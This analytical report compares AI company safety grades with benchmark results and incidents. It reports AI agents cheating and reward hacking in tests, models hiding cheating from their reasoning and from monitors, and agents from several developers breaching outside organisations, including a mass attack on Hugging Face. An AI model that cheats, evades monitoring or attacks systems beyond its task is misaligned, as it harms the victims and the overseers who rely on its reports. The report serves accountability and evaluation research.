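Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) released another test of cheating, *CheatBench*, in September. They set tasks in ten categories and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one task, an agent must work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, while a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices that the file exists.

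The table shows results for the four companies with figures from both tests. Lower rates are better.

| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Gray Swan: runs with cheating | CheatBench: overall cheating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% | Opus 5.5: 11%; Fable 5.1: 46% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 47%; GPT-6 Sol: 72% |
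| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 75% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | Grok 4.7: 78% |

Both tests included Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. All three cheated more in CheatBench, and Opus 5.5 did far better than the other two in both tests. OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile because the two teams tested different versions. OpenAI may have reduced cheating between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, or Gray Swan's scenarios may prompt less cheating from OpenAI's models.

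The rates also depend heavily on how testers write the task. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs. They also warn that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. The models' ranking is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

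### Where the tests support the grades

iAfrica reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. The same two companies lead the Index. xAI, which received a failing grade in the Index, did badly in both tests of cheating.

Tests of safeguards against misuse show a similar pattern. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted attacks far better than those of Google's and xAI's. FAR.AI stresses that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure, because it tried only some of the possible attacks.

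The Index's reviewers already see some model tests, so this agreement is not wholly independent of the Index. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), part of the evidence for the December 2025 edition, lists scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. OpenAI's model scored 0.98 out of 1, Anthropic's 0.92, Google DeepMind's 0.65 and xAI's 0.40. Eight months later, FAR.AI found much the same division between the first two companies and the other two.

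Test results can explain only a little of the Index's ranking. If reviewers gave the nine indicators in Current Harms equal weight, the four benchmark collections would make up about 7% of a company's overall score. None of the four titles refers to reward hacking or prompt injection, though one of the collections comes from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that also produced CheatBench.

The UK AI Security Institute has also tested models for cheating, in exercises that require them to find a hidden string of text by hacking. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the two Anthropic models cheated in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs and the three OpenAI models in 11.4% to 14.1%. Anthropic also ranks above OpenAI in the Index. But the institute tested no other company's models, so its results can't show whether models from companies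 with low grades cheat more.

### Where they do not

Google DeepMind finished third in the Index, well ahead of Meta, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had a higher reward-hacking rate than Grok 4.7 in Gray Swan's test. Google did best on prompt injection. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind.

Reward hacking rates also vary greatly among Google's models. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is 55 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, a wider gap than the one between Anthropic's models and Grok 4.7. Google may have put less work into the behaviour of Flash, its cheaper, faster line, or the newer generation may be better. A tester who chose one Gemini model to represent Google could rank the company near the top or at the bottom, depending on the choice.

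Meta did better in CheatBench than its D+ in the Index would suggest. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39%, second only to Opus 5.5 and ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The two findings are compatible because much of the low grade comes from matters that CheatBench doesn't test, such as Meta's treatment of a former employee and its lack of a plan for controlling highly capable AI.

Six companies appear in both CheatBench and the Index, counting DeepSeek, whose 75% figure comes from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Ranking each company by its best model gives a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the Index. Using its worst model instead lowers the correlation to about 0.5, mainly because Anthropic falls behind Meta. Six companies are too few to prove much, but both correlations suggest that the grades reflect some of how models behave and miss a lot of it.

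SaferAI's low score for Nvidia also fits one of the results, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the model most vulnerable to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. The match may be partly coincidence, because safety frameworks barely address prompt injection. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the unrated developer Moonshot, also did poorly, with attackers succeeding 64.7% of the time.

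A test result can conflict with a grade without showing that the grade is wrong. A careful company may find that its model cheats, tell the public and restrict how people use it. A model may also behave well because a careless developer copied another company's training methods. Tests are most useful for identifying companies that describe strong safeguards in their documents but release models without them.

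Evaluators told NPR that test results often fail to show how a system will behave outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). One of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford University, said the problem grows as evaluators move from testing single models to testing groups of agents working together.

### Who pays for the tests

Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it has close ties to companies it ranks. It developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, and on December 2 it added a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped with an earlier prompt-injection contest (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. OpenAI's models had the lowest reward-hacking rates.

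Nvidia's last place on prompt injection suggests that working with Gray Swan doesn't guarantee a good result. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't easily repeat its work. OpenAI's first place would be more convincing if a tester with no connection to the company got the same result with the same models.

The other testers have different backers. CheatBench and FAR.AI are both run by nonprofits, and the AI Security Institute is part of the British government. FAR.AI calls itself independent, though its leaderboard announcement names no funder. NPR reports that outside evaluators in general face potential conflicts of interest and a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. Testers who need access to unreleased models are especially exposed to this imbalance, because the company can refuse them next time.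 Those who test only released models depend less on the company's goodwill, because anyone with an account can run such tests.

### Incidents the reviewers could not see

The Index includes an indicator on serious incidents, but reviewers can judge only what is public by the cutoff. The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition on July 7, and within three months the public learned of serious incidents at each of the three top-ranked companies.

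| Incident | When it happened | When it became known | Relation to the evidence window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | July 30, when Anthropic disclosed it | **At least partly inside, unseen** |
| A Gemini model entered three companies | May 2026 | September, when confirmation came | **Inside, unseen** |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | July 11–13, 2026 | July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack | After the window had closed |

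*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally. The Index's reviewers considered outside testing of Opus 4.7 when they graded Anthropic's risk assessment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI's account lists reward gaming, their term for reward hacking, among the contributing factors.

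Nothing about the Anthropic and Gemini incidents was public when the reviewers graded the companies, so the reviewers didn't overlook them. But the grades reflect how the companies looked in early June, when important information about at least two of the top three was missing.

How Anthropic's incident should affect its grades depends on when the company found out, which the disclosure date alone doesn't establish. If it knew about the breaches when it answered the institute's survey that spring and left them out, its B+ for Information Sharing looks too generous. If it discovered them only later, the problem lies in its monitoring and test setup, which is more relevant to its Risk Assessment grade.

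The incidents would probably not have changed the ranking. If reviewers had known about the breaches and lowered Anthropic's grade for Current Harms from B- to D+, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.23, to 2.43, still ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. Only a grade near the bottom of the scale in that domain would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI. Google DeepMind would have stayed ahead of Meta even with a zero there. Even a very serious incident therefore has a limited effect on a company's overall score unless reviewers also lower its grades for testing, governance and disclosure.

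### Why counting incidents would mislead

There are several reasons not to rank companies by the incidents in the table. Such a ranking would reverse the Index's order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come last, and DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no incidents in the table, would tie for first with xAI.

Breaking into another organisation takes skill, so a weaker agent with the same tendency to break rules might try and fail, and nobody outside the company would hear about it. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos as able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, at a level no earlier system had shown. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models also cheat less when they come across an opportunity, so the most advanced developers' agents may be more inclined to cheat as well as more capable.

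Leading companies probably also run more agents, which gives rare failures more chances to occur. The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents both happened during tests of hacking ability, and a company that never runs such tests can't have an accident in one. A simple count of incidents would therefore favor DeepSeek and Mistral, which have disclosed no tests for dangerous capabilities.

A developer with poor monitoring could have a clean record because it doesn't notice its agents' misconduct. After its own tests, the AI Security Institute wrote that models "did not reliably report" cheating "when asked", according to CyberScoop. The models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning either, so the institute concluded that detecting it will probably require robust monitoring. Mantas Mazeika, who helped develop CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to evade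 monitors.

Companies choose much of what they disclose. Phan and colleagues describe how Anthropic undid part of a model's training after agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Outsiders know about this because Anthropic wrote about it, but another company could have fixed the same problem without disclosing it.

An invented example shows how these effects can distort incident counts. Company A's agents run a million tasks and cause ten serious breaches, or one per 100,000 tasks. The company detects and discloses eight of them. Company B's agents also cause ten serious breaches, but in only 100,000 tasks, or one per 10,000. It detects and discloses two. Company A therefore has four times as many known incidents, although Company B's agents are ten times as likely to cause a breach on a given task.

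Disclosure bias makes the incident count less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the leading companies are safer. Nobody has measured how many incidents went unreported at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, and the number could be small. Disclosure bias also doesn't account for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim disclosed four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Victims' reports depend less on a developer's openness, and in this case the developer was near the top of the Index.

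Greater capability is also a weak excuse, because a company whose agents can break into other organisations has more reason than its competitors to isolate them. The misconfigured tests suggest that Anthropic fell short on this basic precaution. The fair criticism is that its safeguards did not match its models' abilities, a mismatch that a safety framework is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI's good result in Gray Swan's test is also consistent with the July attack. According to Phan and colleagues, the agents in the attack were running with reduced safeguards, and Gray Swan dates its report on GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17, four months later. The low rate may partly reflect changes OpenAI made in response to the attack. It is evidence about the newer model and doesn't show how careful the company was in July.

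### What a fair comparison would need

To turn incident counts into rates, raters would need each company to publish how many tasks or hours its agents ran, separating internal tests from customers' use and noting which agents could reach the internet. Raters could then compare incidents per million tasks among agents with similar ability and access.

Companies would also need a shared definition of an incident. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One rater could record that as a single incident and another as 700 violations. Either number would be less useful than a severity scale that covered what the agents reached, what harm followed and how long they went unnoticed.

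The hardest figure to get is the detection rate, the share of agents' rule-breaking that a company's monitors catch. An outside auditor could estimate it by secretly staging harmless violations and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 80% of the staged cases and the company reported eight real ones, the true number would be about ten. This works only if the staged cases resemble real misconduct, and making them realistic gets harder as models learn to hide their misconduct.

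The incident record would be much more useful to raters if it showed when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the public or the victim. A long gap before discovery suggests weak monitoring, while a long gap afterwards suggests reluctance to disclose. Raters could also mark which grades they had given without knowing about an incident.

Companies are unlikely to volunteer all this on equal terms, because the first to publish complete figures would look worse than those that published none. A legal duty to report, or auditors with access to every rated company's logs, would remove that disadvantage. NPR reports that in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Even if all six gave auditors their incident records, the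 comparison would leave out Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the five lowest-ranked companies in the Index.

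## Whether ratings change what developers do

Research on environmental ratings suggests that a bad rating can lead a company to improve. There is much less evidence for frontier AI. More companies now answer the AI Safety Index's survey, and Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy five months after the Future of Life Institute advised it to. But new laws in California and Europe pushed companies toward similar changes over the same period. The highest-rated companies also kept their rankings after loosening some of their most important promises.

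### How a grade could matter

A grade has no legal force, so it can affect a company only through people the company depends on, or by showing that a better practice is workable.

Campaigners approach employees more directly than any other group. Stelling and colleagues cite four earlier works for the claim that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This is plausible for frontier developers, which compete for a small number of researchers, but proof would need something like a record of candidates who turned down offers because of a grade. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, tries to work through existing staff. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI asks employees of companies without a public whistleblowing policy to raise the matter with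 their leaders.

Business customers may inherit legal and operational risks from a model they build on, which gives them a reason to look at ratings. The Index doesn't help them much, because a bank choosing between two OpenAI models would find the same grade for both.

Investors already press companies on some subjects that raters cover. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that shareholder representatives have called on Google to improve its whistleblowing systems. This shows that investors can care about such subjects, but it doesn't show that a rating prompted them. Investor pressure is also more limited at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Stanford University (2025) listed among the most valuable private companies in history, because a private company can choose its investors more freely.

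Regulators could use ratings to find weak points in safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, possibly because both draw on established risk management, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials followed the raters.

Imitation is the best-documented way that ratings change what developers do. When one company adopts a practice, its rivals find it harder to call the practice impossible. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told four companies to publish their whistleblowing policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". Anthropic published its policy that December. OpenAI later revised its own, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggested that the two companies' steps could put pressure on others.

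Companies can copy weaker practices too. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision to its framework that lets it justify a release partly by citing marginal risk. Stelling and colleagues found nothing like it in the previous version. When DeepMind made the change, Anthropic and OpenAI already had clauses that tied their safeguards to competitors' behaviour.

### What happened in other industries

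The closest research is on KLD Research & Analytics, an agency that rated companies' environmental and social records for investors. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected poor ratings to have the most effect on companies that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain from improving.

Testing this is difficult because a heavily polluting company has more pollution to cut, whether or not anyone rates it. Chatterji and Toffel (2007), in *Shamed and Able*, an earlier version of the research, therefore used a natural experiment, a change that the researchers did not control. The agency had started rating additional companies. The researchers tracked the environmental performance of more than 650 American companies and found that, among those with bad ratings, the ones with cheap ways to improve improved most. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*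 reports the broader result that poorly rated companies tended to cut toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none.

A rating can also affect companies other than the one it describes. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) combined KLD's ratings of manufacturers with the pollution figures that companies must report to the government. They found that rated companies cut emissions further when more of their peers were rated, and that some unrated companies also responded. If AI companies behave similarly, adding Moonshot or Xiaomi to the Index might influence the companies already in it.

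Good ratings may lead companies to do less. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which favourable ratings led companies to perform worse on social responsibility afterwards, possibly because a company with a secure reputation sees less need to spend money on it. If bad ratings lead some companies to improve and good ratings lead others to do less, the average effect on an industry could be close to zero even though individual companies react strongly.

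KLD's praise was also less informative than its criticism. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that companies with more environmental "concerns" later polluted slightly more and broke environmental rules slightly more often. KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict either. A company could therefore have improved its rating by collecting strengths, with no visible benefit to the environment.

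These findings only partly apply to AI. The researchers had hundreds of companies to compare, while the Index grades nine. More importantly, they had a measure of pollution that did not come from the rater. Nobody collects a comparable figure for how carefully companies handle dangerous models, so a study of AI ratings would often have to rely on later grades to judge whether earlier ones had worked. It would then count a company as a success even if the company had only learned what graders like.

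### Answers to the survey

Developers have responded to AI ratings most clearly by answering the AI Safety Index's survey. Two companies took part in the first edition, and five did in each of the last two. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records no response from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta in July 2025, but all three have answered since.

No law requires companies to answer the Index's survey, so the Index deserves credit for the information they supply. The Future of Life Institute (2025) told companies that it planned to publish their responses in full, so the public as well as the reviewers would be able to read them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google used the survey to explain its procedures and timeframes for investigating complaints, and xAI used it to describe the role that oversees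 its whistleblowing system.

Tegmark went further, telling Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation "shows that they care". He may be right, but he leads the organisation that runs the survey, and Axios quotes no company confirming his claim. A company also gives up much less by answering 35 questions than by delaying a model.

In 2026 the number of respondents stayed at five only because Meta joined as xAI dropped out. Participation is voluntary, so the Index can lose a source of evidence whenever a company chooses not to respond.

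### Anthropic's whistleblowing policy

Anthropic's decision to publish a whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change that a rating helped cause. The timing is consistent with a rating's influence, but also with that of several other pressures.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its policy after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements |
| July 2025 | The Index advises Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs; AIWI starts a campaign with the same demand |
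| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses California's SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers, and the governor signs it |
| November 2025 | The Index's evidence sheet records Anthropic's survey answer that it plans to share more soon |
| December 2025 | The new edition of the Index appears on December 2, and AIWI reports Anthropic's publication on December 18 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

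AIWI calls Anthropic the first major AI company to publish such a policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". That seems too strong, since a law with new protections for whistleblowers was two weeks from taking effect. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) also quotes a passage of the EU's Code of Practice that lists publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. The Code doesn't require this, so Anthropic still had a choice.

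The Index's influence is hard to separate from the campaign's. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so a company that followed the Index's advice was also doing what AIWI wanted. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported the decision in advance, but neither it nor AIWI quotes Anthropic giving a reason.

The other three companies received the same advice on the same day, and none had published a policy a year later. Neither the Index's advice nor the approach of SB 53 was therefore enough by itself. Some companies may resist such pressure. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

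The policy Anthropic published is also narrower than the Index called for. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, while separate, still private policies cover other misconduct. But Anthropic promised to monitor compliance and have it reviewed internally and externally, which AIWI says no frontier company had publicly committed to before.

### What became of the other advice

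The whistleblowing request was one of several that the institute made in July 2025 and described as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its findings a year later show that companies followed little of the advice.

| Advice in July 2025 | Companies | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published part of its policy; the others had not published theirs |
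| Publish a safety framework | DeepSeek, Z.ai | Neither had done so |
| Assess risks more thoroughly and publish the tests | DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Z.ai | Meta had run more tests; xAI had published some, with large gaps; reviewers found little to assess at the other two |
| Publish a first plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven graded companies | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three |

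Chatterji and Toffel's findings suggest that companies, especially those with poor grades, would respond to the requests that are easiest to meet. Meta, which had a D, fits that pattern to some extent, but DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had both failed, do not.

A company can also follow the advice and end up with a weaker policy. The institute told xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI published a final version the next month, as it had already planned, but dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

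The strongest evidence against a large effect is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all loosened their pause commitments and kept the top three places in the ranking. Anthropic's framework grade even rose. A company that cared only about its grade would have learned that it could loosen its commitment without a visible penalty.

Anthropic has little reason to worry about its rank in any case. It leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and dropping a full letter grade in two of the six domains would lower its score by about 0.33. Its retreat resembles what happened to KLD's favourably rated companies, but one case isn't enough to show that good grades made Anthropic complacent. The company cited its competitors as the reason for the change.

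### Separating ratings from law

Legal deadlines explain much of the new safety documentation better than ratings do. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to upcoming American and European deadlines. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* dates the company's Frontier Compliance Framework to December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. xAI's new framework is dated December 31, the day before the law took effect.

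Ratings may still have influenced what companies wrote in these documents. A lawyer drafting a framework for California could look at SaferAI's comments on the last version and fix the gaps. Researchers would need drafts, interviews or a company's own account of why it changed a passage to show that this happened.

Comparing companies that joined the Index at different times could also help. Mistral received its first grade in July 2026. MiniMax, which also promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so by late 2025, has no grade. If Mistral now publishes one and MiniMax does not, the Index might be the reason, or European law might be. With so few companies, researchers could not rule out either explanation.

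For now, the survey answers are the only change that can be attributed to a rating with much confidence. The Index may have contributed to Anthropic's whistleblowing policy and to Meta's additional tests. There is no good reason to attribute the 2026 frameworks as a whole to ratings.

### How to raise a score without becoming safer

One of SaferAI's criteria asks whether a company has a committee of managers responsible for AI risk. G42 scored 90% for naming a board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. OpenAI, which scored zero, could raise its score by adding a paragraph that gave four existing executives the same title and duties, even if they met only once a year and approved whatever the company had already decided.

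If SaferAI weighted its 20 governance criteria equally, going from zero to 90% on this criterion would raise OpenAI's governance score by 4.5 points and its overall score by about 1.1 points. OpenAI would then match Anthropic's score in SaferAI's December 2025 ranking without changing any model or safeguard.

SaferAI has some protection against this because it marks down discretionary wording and publishes its reasoning. Its scorers also judge separately whether anyone can challenge management's decisions and whether auditors check the process, so a company with a committee in name only would have to make up several more arrangements to score well on governance as a whole. That could still work, because the scorers read only the company's framework.

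The Index's indicator on whistleblowing transparency has a similar weakness. A company could improve its evidence on this indicator by posting its existing policy online unchanged, which would give no added protection to an employee afraid to report a dangerous model.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy still has some value, because outsiders can point out its faults and staff may discover a channel they didn't know about. But it could also do harm by leading employees to trust an unsafe channel. AIWI cites figures from the US securities regulator in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start internally anyway, so the figure doesn't show that internal reporting causes retaliation, but it does show why a reassuring policy isn't enough.

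The Index guards against this by using separate indicators for the policy's quality and the company's record. The institute also says it chooses indicators that favour demonstrated measures over stated commitments. It is less consistent in the Safety Frameworks domain, where companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety pledges, although one reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic".

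### What law and access add

Raters can't demand documents, question staff or punish a company for breaking a promise. Several new arrangements give someone that power or access, but most won't automatically give raters any information.

| Arrangement | Position in November 2026 | Blind spot it could remove | What it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force for ten months | Whether a company follows its own framework | Whether the framework is strict enough |
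| EU Code of Practice and the European Commission's powers | Enforcement powers three months old | Whether unpublished evidence supports a company's claims | Whatever officials keep confidential |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual independent audits due from 2028 | Whether the company's account of its procedures is true | Anything outside the auditor's brief |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Pledges two months old | How staff test models and make decisions before release | Practice at companies that made no such pledge |

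SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which must cover models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days of discovery, although the reports go to state officials and not the public.

The threat of a fine also gives a company a reason to write "we may", even though SaferAI gives more points for "we will". A company that accepted the lower score would be making its framework vaguer just as the law made frameworks matter more.

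Employees are most likely to notice when a company ignores its framework. SB 53 gives them more protection, but Transformer reports that the law defines employees more narrowly than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, and sets a higher bar for the information they may disclose. Some people who see a problem may therefore still lack clear protection.

The EU's AI Office receives the frameworks of companies that sign the Code of Practice, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials could use these powers to find out whether a company that publishes little is careful or careless, but raters could learn this only if the Commission published its findings.

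The Illinois audits could test company reports that the Index's staff now have to take on trust. However, if auditors check only procedure, as in the outside reviews Anthropic promised in May 2025, they could confirm that a company ran a test on time but would not assess whether the test could catch a dangerous model.

Embedded evaluators could see more than an annual auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch a team decide what to do about a bad result and examine models that the company uses internally before outsiders test them. They could also get some sense of whether staff feel able to raise problems, which raters can hardly judge from documents.

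The pledges become useful to raters once the companies say who the evaluators are, which records they can see and who pays them. The Index already includes questions about outside testers' financial, governance and commercial ties, and its raters could ask the same questions about these evaluators. The most important term is whether evaluators can publish criticism without the company's approval. No framework in SaferAI's study, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, contained a promise to allow this.
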